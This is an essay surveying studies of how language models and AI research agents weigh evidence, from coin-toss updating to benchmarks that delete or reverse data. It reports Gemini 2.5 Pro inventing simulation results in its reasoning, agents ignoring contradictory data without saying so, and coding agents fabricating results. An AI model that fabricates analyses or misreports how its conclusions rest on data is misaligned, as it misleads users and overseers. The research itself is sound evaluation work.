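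Qwen3.8-27B fits Li and colleagues' account less well, because its altered answer lasted at least as long as one from a real record. Most of its layers carry a running state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might explain the difference, but they tested only one such model in this way. They also could not add weight by altering activations. Adding the typical difference between long and short records left a short record worth 3 to 5 tosses in Llama, compared with 17 for a real record of 64. The support for their account is therefore indirect, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet traced how attention recovers the evidence.

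It helps that the researchers wrote down seven predictions, based on the smaller models, before running the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They predicted that the weight a model gives to evidence would depend on the question and on the form of the evidence, and this held in five of six cases. Their more detailed predictions about how the weight would vary held in only three of the eight cases they could check.

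### Writing the counts down

The errors nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason in writing before answering. When these models answered directly in the same experiment, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses when shown a record, and of 16 to 107 when shown a summary. After written reasoning, they gave them the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

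The models' written reasoning shows that they copied the numbers of heads and tails from the summary, or counted them in the record, then added the new tosses and calculated a single proportion from the total. Between 94% and 99% of each model's texts combined the old and new counts this way. Including the old tosses in the sum as "64" automatically gives them the right weight.

Counting was the models' weak point. Given a summary of 64 tosses, they gave the answer that followed from the true counts 94% to 99% of the time, but given a record, they did so 64% to 79% of the time. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads where there were 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount made a difference to the answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that followed from the count it had written. The models also used two to three times as many tokens on a record as on a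 summary, with a median of about 11,000 per record for the largest of the three.

In some tests, though, the context contained no old tosses, only a statement that a source put the probability of heads at, say, 25%, and that the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time on earlier tasks. When new tosses followed, a model's answer depended on how much weight it gave the source, which counting alone couldn't determine. Qwen3.8-27B usually ignored the source and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, given the tosses. Qwen3.5-122B mixed the stated figure with the tosses in proportion to the source's accuracy about as often as it ignored the source.

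Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models through their ordinary replies. With written reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave 64 tosses the weight of 67 to 72 when it saw them as a record, but only 39 to 49 when it saw them as a summary. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms about the right weight, at 58 to 64. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did too, at 66, but users can't switch off its written reasoning, and it reasoned in writing on nearly every question.

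Gemini 4 Argon's result is the most interesting of these because the model used written reasoning on only 5% of the questions. This suggests that a model can get the weight right without writing out the counts, but outsiders can't check what happens before the reply because the companies don't publish how their models work. These figures also can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the researchers had to place the question differently for the proprietary models. On the next-toss question, Qwen3-235B had weighed a summary and a record about equally, but this change alone made it give the summary 2.7 times the weight of the record.

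A coin is a convenient test because the right answer is exact and the numbers of heads and tails sum up all the evidence. Few real questions are like this. A doctor can't add up a rash, a fever and a mother's account of her child's week, so she has to judge how strongly each points to measles. Good results with coins therefore show that a model can combine evidence correctly once it is given as counts, which is only part of evaluating evidence.

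### Guessing animals and identifying proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on evidence from several different questions or experiments. To apply Bayes' rule to such evidence, one multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of each result under that hypothesis, then scales the products so that they add up to 1.

In one test, Filbry and colleagues had a model play 20 Questions, in which it tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking questions such as "Does it swim?" The model kept a list of candidate animals and, after each answer, rated how well every candidate fitted all the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's judgements when it considered each question separately. Suppose the model gives each of three answers a probability of 0.9 if the animal is a beaver, and gives the same probabilities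 if it is an otter, except that one answer gets only 0.1. The beaver should then be nine times as probable as the otter. The model could be wrong about otters and still pass, because the test is whether its overall judgement agrees with its separate ones.

Their second test, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer to compare the model's answer with. The researchers invented proteins with names like Xylocorein and Nebulase, so the model couldn't know anything about them from training. They told the model how the properties of each protein vary and what each experiment measures, and it had to work out which protein it was dealing with. In the simple version, each experiment reveals the exact value of one property, and a standard formula gives the answer.

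Without written reasoning, all five models did badly on both tests. By the end, the probability they gave the true animal or protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. The better models often picked the most probable protein but got the probabilities wrong. In one example with four proteins, the measured value was about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. All four were equally probable at the start, so Xylocorein should have ended at 97%. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave it 64% and Nebulase 36%.

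With written reasoning, the same model got this example exactly right and did as well as the ideal Bayesian over the whole simple version. It wrote down the formula, put in the numbers for each protein in turn and scaled the results. The remaining mistakes, in this and other models, were mostly arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. In 20 Questions, written reasoning also helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

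Developers have often assumed that models can't do this kind of updating, so they let the model make only small judgements and have an ordinary program combine them. Filbry and colleagues compared one such system for playing 20 Questions with three reasoning models playing on their own. The models did about as well as the system.

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on each other in complicated ways. No formula gives the answer, but simulating many random cases can approximate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, correctly identified the need for a simulation. It couldn't run one, but its reasoning continued as if it had, and it made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations instead. When they let it write and run code, it ran a real simulation with a million samples for each protein. The table shows the probabilities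 it gave in one example.

| Protein | Written reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

The zeros in the third column rule out Luminase and Somatoplexin permanently, whatever later experiments show, because zero times anything is zero. The invented simulation is more worrying for anyone who reads the reasoning, because it looks just like a proper analysis. Gemma-4-31B didn't invent a simulation in the same situation, so not all models do this. Filbry and colleagues saw only Google's summary of Gemini's reasoning, and Gemini was the only model they tried with code.

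ProteinWorld, like the coin, leaves out an important part of evaluating evidence. The researchers told the model exactly how probable each result was for each protein. A scientist usually has to judge these probabilities from what she knows about the experiment. The model does have to judge them in 20 Questions, but nobody checks whether its judgements are right.

### Updating without written reasoning

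Written reasoning makes a big difference to how well models update. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update sensibly without it. They used models that had gone through only the first stage of training, predicting text, and read the probabilities directly from the models instead of having them write anything.

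In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured how much more probable the model found one name than the other, first without this sentence in the context and then with it. Separately, they measured how probable the model found the sentence itself after each author's name. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

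$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the model's odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved according to the model's own probabilities. Imran and colleagues call the correlation between the two sides, over 6,460 comparisons, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

All the models had a positive coefficient, including 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, and 0.74 for a Qwen model with almost 15 billion. The coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters ($r = 0.906$). Larger models are therefore better at changing their confidence more for evidence that should matter more.

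A high correlation doesn't mean the updates are the right size. If a model always moved its odds half as far as it should on a logarithmic scale, its correlation would still be 1. All the models moved too little, and even the best moved only about half as far as they should have. For Llama-3.1-8B, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would typically multiply them by about 1.9. Imran and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suspect it has something to do with how unusual the evidence sentences are as text.

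This also explains how size can help in Imran and colleagues' study but not in Li and colleagues'. A larger model may be better at telling strong evidence from weak but no better at tracking how much evidence it has received. The model sizes in the two studies also overlap very little, since Imran and colleagues tested no model above 15 billion parameters and Li and colleagues tested none below 8 billion.

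Evidence can also be wrong or irrelevant. *From Evidence to Belief* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on questions about science, trivia and school mathematics. The models were given different kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a level of confidence. Correct and relevant text had the right effect. On the science questions, it raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. Adding some false sentences that contradicted the true ones hardly changed either figure.

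False text had less predictable effects. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% when it read false text, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o became less confident, which seems more sensible. Irrelevant text lowered confidence in most tests, but did less harm when it was obviously irrelevant. For example, a passage about another science topic distracted the models from a science question more than the solution to a mathematics problem did.

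These results are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and false text could change the answer. If GPT-3.5 replaces its own answer to a mathematics problem with the one in the text, its higher confidence is in a different claim. It has relied on a bad source, but it hasn't become more confident in a claim that the text counted against. To test how evidence against a claim affects confidence, researchers would have to keep asking about the same claim, as Imran and colleagues did. The study also had no human participants to compare the models with, and OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

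### Training models to update

If models update badly when they answer directly, they might just need training in how to update. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried such training in research published in 2026, using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. The user's tastes stay the same, so the model should gradually work out what they are.

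The researchers trained one copy of a model to recommend the flight the user actually preferred, and another to recommend what an ideal Bayesian would have recommended on the evidence so far. The Bayesian's recommendations are sometimes wrong because the evidence is incomplete. For example, if the user has only chosen a flight that was both the cheapest and the shortest, nobody can tell yet whether price or duration matters more to her. One might therefore expect training on the user's actual preferences to work better.

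Training on users' real choices worked worse than training on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested these models again in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The copy of Google's Gemma 2 that had learned from the Bayesian agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy that had learned from users' choices. The original model did little better than choosing at random among the three flights. The Bayesian's recommendations depend only on what the model has seen. Users' choices were probably less useful for training because they depend partly on tastes the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model can't learn to work them out from the evidence.

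The two copies also made different kinds of mistakes. When the copy that had learned from the Bayesian was wrong, it usually favoured the Bayesian's second choice, and it gave the worst flight an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other copy. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either copy, as Bayes' rule requires.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from the models' activations, what the ideal Bayesian would believe about the user's tastes. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked well for the copy that had learned from the Bayesian, less well for the other copy and not at all for the original model. To find out whether the models used these apparent beliefs, the researchers also altered them. This partly changed the recommendations of the copy that had learned from the Bayesian. Transferring that copy's apparent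 beliefs to the other copy made the other copy more Bayesian, though still less so than the first.

This suggests that a model can hold something like uncertain beliefs in its activations and use them to choose, without writing anything down. But the researchers found no significant tendency for a model to recommend better flights when the beliefs they decoded were more accurate. The experiments also cover one narrow task, so they don't show whether the training teaches a model to update its views about diseases or witnesses.

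### Who evaluates the evidence?

Most of these models gave evidence the wrong weight when they answered directly and got much closer to the right weight when they reasoned in writing. A language model may therefore be able to evaluate evidence, provided it does so in writing. It may instead be that the evaluation takes place in the written text and not in the model's internal state, and that the model only reads the result from the text.

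Several of Li and colleagues' findings support the more sceptical conclusion. The model gave the old tosses the right weight once the number 64 appeared in the text, and if it had miscounted, it answered from the wrong number. If the model had its own sense of how much evidence it had, its answers would presumably depend less on whether the tosses came as letters or as counts. Gemini's imaginary simulation also shows that a model can write what looks like an evaluation of the evidence without carrying one out.

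But the models wrote that text, and they worked out for themselves that they should count the tosses and pool the old ones with the new. In the simple version of ProteinWorld they picked out the relevant figures and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and in the hard version Gemini recognized that no exact solution was possible. The text stores intermediate results such as "27 heads in 64 tosses", but the model still has to work out which results it needs and how to combine them.

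Models can respond to evidence without writing out their reasoning, so the more sceptical conclusion is also too strong if it denies this. The odds given by Imran and colleagues' models moved in the right direction about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and Gemma 2 learned to recommend flights much as an ideal Bayesian would. But the coin experiments suggest that the open models Li and colleagues tested do not have a settled internal degree of belief, along with its evidential weight, that they use whatever the question.

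Counting the tosses in writing may not matter much to whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. Different tosses lead to a different count, and a different count leads to a different answer. The dispositional account of basing requires only that a belief would change if the reason for it did. The chain from tosses to answer seems to meet that requirement, even though part of it runs through written text.

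People with pen and paper are in a similar position. Someone who reads a string of 64 Hs and Ts will probably have to count them, and may well write the totals down. If she counts 26 heads instead of 27, she will get the wrong answer too, but we would still say that she had evaluated the evidence. People without paper are not very good at this either. Li and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who found that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Someone who makes this mistake will be more confident that a coin favours heads after four heads in five tosses than after 60 in 100, although the longer series is better evidence.

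Tom still differs from these models. If he loses his notes, he will remember that he watched dozens of tosses, and he won't abandon his view after seeing three more. When the researchers hid tosses from Llama-3.1-8B, those tosses lost most of their effect. Tom can also use his rough sense of how much he has seen when someone asks the question in another way, whereas Qwen3.5-397B gave the same summary a weight of 9 for one question and 25 for another.

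Li and colleagues tested no people, so we can't tell how unusual the models are without people's results on the same questions. People might also weigh a list of 64 tosses differently from a summary of it. Comparing people and models on testimony would tell us more than comparing them on tosses. Neither can decide how far to trust a source that has been right 95% of the time just by counting, and the models disagreed about what to do with testimony even when they reasoned in writing.

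## Do research agents' conclusions follow their data?

A research agent is a language model that runs tools and analyses in a loop to answer a scientific question. It might open a file of gene measurements, write a program to compare two groups of cells, read the output, decide what to compute next, and eventually give an answer. Research agents often work on subjects that their training text covers well, so an agent may know the expected answer before it opens the file. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the data.

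### Two agents with the same transcript

Benchmarks for research agents usually supply a question and a dataset, then compare the agent's final answer with a fixed answer key. Some also have another language model read the transcript of the agent's work. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) argue that neither method can establish that an answer came from the data.

Suppose two students measure the boiling point of water, read 100°C on the thermometer and report 100°C. If the thermometer had read 93°C, one would have reported 93°C, but the other would still have reported 100°C because that is the textbook figure. A teacher couldn't tell from their identical reports which student relied on the thermometer.

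The proof has the same structure. Write $E$ for the data, $\tau$ for the transcript of everything an agent does and sees, $a$ for its answer and $c^*$ for the key. Suppose an agent $\pi$ produces $\tau$ and $a$ from $E$. We can then describe a second agent, $\tilde{\pi}$, that takes exactly the same steps on $E$ and gives the same answer. On changed data that support a different answer, $\pi$ switches to the new answer and $\tilde{\pi}$ keeps the old one. An evaluator that sees only the original run computes a score

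$$M(\tau, a, c^*)$$

and has to give both agents the same score, because all three inputs are the same. But only $\pi$'s answer depends on the evidence.

The proof does not show that any real agent behaves like $\tilde{\pi}$, which could be as contrived as Block's lookup-table machine. Transcripts can still be useful, since an agent that never opens the file clearly hasn't used it. Tests with changed data have the same limit as transcripts, because two agents could agree on every version a researcher tries and differ on the next one. Such tests therefore provide evidence that an agent's conclusions depend on its data, but not proof. They are still more direct than reading a single transcript, because they show what the agent does when the data are different.

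### Deleting the gene that was the answer

Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of individual cells. One question asked which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 (the correct answer) and PAX7. In the study's data, PECAM1 stands out more clearly in endothelial cells than the other three genes.

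They made three new versions of the data:

1. In the harmless version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels. The data still supported PECAM1.
2. In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1, so the data no longer settled the question.
3. In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data supported PAX7.

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that shows which answer the data support, and recomputed it on every version to check that their edits had worked. They also removed clues to the edits from the files. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file.

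After PECAM1 was deleted from the dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". This answer received full marks on the benchmark.

The researchers ran six agents on this question, 16 times in total. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original and harmless versions. They also did so after the deletion, although the three runs with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the question could not be decided from the data. On the reversed version, those three runs and two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra switched to PAX7, while the other 11 kept PECAM1.

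After the deletion, the two GPT runs may have reached PECAM1 by elimination. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so someone who knows this can rule them out without measuring PECAM1. The 11 runs that never changed their answer look more like recall, but Zhang and Li inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not observe what happened inside the models.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

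To get credit for evidence-grounded accuracy, an agent has to answer correctly on the original data and respond properly to both changes. When the evidence is withdrawn, it must change its answer or state that the data do not support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must give the answer that the new data support. Write $E_w$ for the withdrawn version, $E_r$ for the reversed one, $c'$ for the answer that $E_r$ supports, and $\text{flag}$ for a statement that the data do not support an answer. Then evidence-grounded accuracy is

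$$\Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \;\text{and}\; \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \;\text{or}\; \text{flag}(E_w)\big) \;\text{and}\; a(E_r) = c'\,\big]$$

On the tendon question, accuracy was 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16. The table gives the results for all 18 questions. Biomni is a biomedical agent that ran Claude Sonnet 5 here, and the researchers didn't run it without data.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
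|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The agents in the first three rows averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it, a gain of only 12 percentage points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. After a withdrawal, they reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. After a reversal, they followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

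Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. Those changes could just be different guesses. Under a stricter version of the measure, which counts only runs where the agent reports the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

### Hiding the gene names

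An agent might fail to follow reversed data because it analyses data badly, or because it gives more weight to what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions and replaced the gene names in the data, question text and answer options with codes such as "G21386", so the measurements still supported the same answers.

Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these ten questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing among four options. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. The agents now followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT agents changed similarly, with GPT-5.6-Sol following 93% of reversals, up from 53%, and GPT-5.6-Terra following 87%, also up from 53%.

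So the agents could analyse the data well enough, and usually reached the conclusion the data supported when they couldn't recognise the genes. With the names visible, however, agents followed reversals in 62% of runs where the model had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. We would expect the first figure to be lower if knowing the answer made an agent ignore the data. The experiment with hidden names is the better test because it compares agents on the same questions, but hiding a name also removes any other clues it might give about how to analyse the data.

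### When should an agent distrust its data?

Whether an agent should have followed reversed data depends on how plausible the data were. A student at sea level whose thermometer reads 93°C in boiling water should suspect the thermometer, but at 2,000 metres water does boil at about 93°C, so a student there who gets that reading and reports 100°C has ignored good evidence.

In one reversal, Zhang and Li moved the activity of a gene called RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO was highest in cones, concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. This counts as a failure to follow the evidence, but Sonnet was right that the column was faulty, because the researchers had altered it. Bayes' rule can also favour the old answer. If someone starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 on rods, and the file favours cones by 50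 to 1, the odds should still be 20 to 1 on rods.

PECAM1 is also a reasonable answer to the tendon question as worded. The question was which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and deleting a gene from a file does not change which gene the original scientists used.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but they note that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They also observe that agents treated data as mistaken precisely when the data contradicted the expected answer. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as changes in the proportions of different cells, only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

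The first reply seems strongest to me, because a reader needs to know if an agent has overruled its data, even for good reasons. But the agents gave more indication of this than their answers alone show. Their average confidence was 90 out of 100 on the original data, 77 after a reversal and 69 after a withdrawal. After a reversal, agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the new data. Evidence-grounded accuracy gives agents no credit for reporting, after a reversal, that the data didn't fully support their answer.

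The multiple-choice format also gave agents no way to report that evidence was missing. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", Claude agents never chose it on the original data but chose it in 57% of runs where evidence had been withdrawn. With this option, the benchmark's credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31% after withdrawals, but only from 30% to 21% after reversals. The forced choice therefore explains many of the failures after withdrawals, but not most of those after reversals.

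The researchers used only 18 of the 193 questions in that part of the benchmark because they needed questions that a single statistic could settle. They ran most agents three times on each version. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for how often it follows reversed data is 39% to 80%, so the agents' ranking could easily change with more questions. Every agent lost more than a third of its accuracy under the new measure, which is harder to attribute to chance, but this result may not hold for questions with less familiar answers.

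Four problems with invented genetic data give some idea of how agents behave when they have nothing to recall. The Claude agents got most of them wrong, but when the data changed, their answers changed correctly about as often as repeated runs on the same data agreed. In one problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87. Both answers scored zero on the benchmark because they were too far from the true values, even though Opus had correctly reversed the sign after the swap.

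### Judges that reward the expected answer

A benchmark with a fixed answer key penalises an agent for following reversed data. Zhang and Li measured this by comparing pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the data and one that did not. A good evaluator would almost always give the run that followed the data a higher score, but the benchmark did so with a probability of 0.11, counting ties as half.

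A language model that reads the whole transcript could in principle do better, since missing or contradictory evidence is often mentioned there. But when the judge had the original key in its context, the probability was 0.12 with Opus 5.5 and 0.10 with GPT-5.6-Sol. In one case, the researchers had removed every cell from teeth with deep decay. Three agents reported that these cells were missing, then answered a question about deep decay from general knowledge, and the Opus judge gave each of them 7 out of 10.

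The judges' instructions didn't mention that the data might have changed, so it was natural for them to rely on the key. When the researchers added that matching the key was not enough, and that an answer should score low if the agent's own analysis didn't support it, the probabilities rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The Opus judge also lowered the three scores from 7 to 3. The transcripts therefore contained useful information about whether the answers had support, but the judges made little use of it under the ordinary instructions.

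### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains and examined transcripts of the runs. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions were in a solution or how a hidden circuit was wired. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

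To study how the agents reasoned, they turned a sample of transcripts into graphs:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each transcript, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement.
2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between related steps. An arrow might connect a hypothesis to a test of it, or a result to a judgement based on it.
3. The researchers searched the graphs for patterns. A result with no arrow to any later hypothesis or judgement counted as unused evidence. If evidence led the agent to replace one hypothesis with another, this counted as refutation-driven revision.

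In one transcript, Claude was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the correct one. It never used the list and instead guessed structures one by one. In another, it simulated a spectrum for its favoured molecule and found six hydrogen atoms where the experiment had shown three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted that same molecule as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong.

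The agent left evidence unused in 68% of transcripts and revised a hypothesis because it had been refuted in 26%. In 53%, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

The 68% is the share of transcripts with at least one unused result, so a longer transcript has more chances to qualify. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best on the tasks and tended to call the most tools, left evidence unused in 81% of its transcripts, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS. Human scientists also collect results that turn out not to matter, so we can't tell how bad 68% is without the same figure for them. The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to replace it.

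The labels could also have inflated the amount of unused evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues told the annotating model to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and evidence counts as unused when an arrow is missing. Experts who reviewed 25 transcripts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels, but they seem to have judged the arrows it drew rather than looked for ones it had missed. The figures for individual models also conflict. Claude's rate of refutation-driven revision is 41% in one part of the appendix and 4% in another.

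A transcript also may not show what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time. An agent could likewise use a result without mentioning it. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, which is more likely in a long experiment than in a multiple-choice question. Agents' reports can also exaggerate how much their conclusions rest on data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark of machine-learning research in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

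GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The results therefore don't show how often current agents leave evidence unused. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the software around it, so a newer model might change the results considerably.

### Can a sound result come from unsound reasoning?

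Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it" until developers train models to reason better. They argue that an agent may ignore contrary evidence and still get the right answer, but nobody knows whether it will be right about the next problem.

A reliabilist would judge the agents' results by how often the process that produced them succeeds. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on some of the tasks with a known procedure, even though agents left evidence unused most often on this kind of task, in 82% of transcripts. If an agent nearly always gets such tasks right, a reliabilist can call its results justified whatever the graphs look like. On the hardest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks, identifying ions and identifying molecules, even the best agents scored below 60%. The chance that an agent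 would succeed on all of four to six attempts at such tasks was below 5%. A reliabilist would agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that the agents' results on these tasks aren't justified.

A result can also be justified independently of how an agent found it. The clearest examples are mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so an accepted proof is valid even if the agent that wrote it ignored much of what it had learned.

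For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), the mathematicians gave a system called AxiomProver the statement of a new theorem in number theory, and it found a proof that Lean verified. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote them in Lean, while the author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements. These cases don't strictly contradict the claim, because the justification comes from the check rather than from how the proof was generated. But they show that we can know a result is true even if a poor process produced it.

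Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind, because the kernel checks only the proof, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains. According to a preprint mentioned in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), parts of the Navier–Stokes proof announced by OpenAI do not match their Lean versions. This is a weakness, but comparing a statement with its intended meaning is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

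Conclusions from data have no equivalent of the kernel. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as their choices were defensible, and each found what it had been asked to find.

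The two results conflict less than they seem to from the agents' conclusions alone. The first agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first result.

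Agents can also reach different conclusions without being told to find a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data in four fields. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that conclusions also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. A program that runs without errors therefore justifies a conclusion from data much less than a proof that passes the kernel justifies a theorem.

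New experiments can independently check an agent's prediction, but confirming the prediction does not confirm the agent's explanation of it. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that agents reproduced the right observable quantity in a simulation when told what it was. When agents had to choose it themselves, three of five defended their choices with physically incorrect explanations.

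### Keeping a record of hypotheses

One proposed remedy is to make agents write down their hypotheses and how each result changes their confidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record. An agent enters a hypothesis with a starting probability and a testable prediction. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and for computed results it must also certify that the calculation was sound. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. In one example, a hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16, so the agent could mark it as refuted. The system never deletes an entry, so a person can read the whole history.

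A test of the system used GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour. An agent that planned its work without the record spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. An agent with the record changed a belief after evidence 78% of the time. Each kind of agent had only three runs. The comparison was also bound to favour the record somewhat, because the system automatically counted an update when an agent attached evidence and changed a probability, and the agent without the record had no tool for doing this.

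The agent sets the probabilities itself and judges whether its own calculations are sound. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi think this could mean either that the agent was confident only when it should have been or that it never tested those hypotheses severely enough. Zhang and Li's argument also applies to a record, because the record is part of the transcript. Two agents could produce the same record from the original data and respond differently to changed data.

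There is still some evidence that records improve an agent's conclusions. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents wrote their beliefs as models of cause and effect and revised them after each experiment. They predicted results more accurately than a baseline agent and needed fewer experiments. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses a tree of hypotheses and evidence to guide what an agent tests next. Better predictions on new experiments are more convincing than a tidy record, because an agent can't get them just by writing that its beliefs have changed.

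### Trying to prove the claim wrong

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which an agent that finds a result should look for other explanations, run the tests most likely to disprove its conclusion, and publish these attempts with the result. Scientists have long known that this is good practice but have often lacked the time. Because agents can run extra analyses quickly, Fa and Culjak think there is now less excuse for leaving them out.

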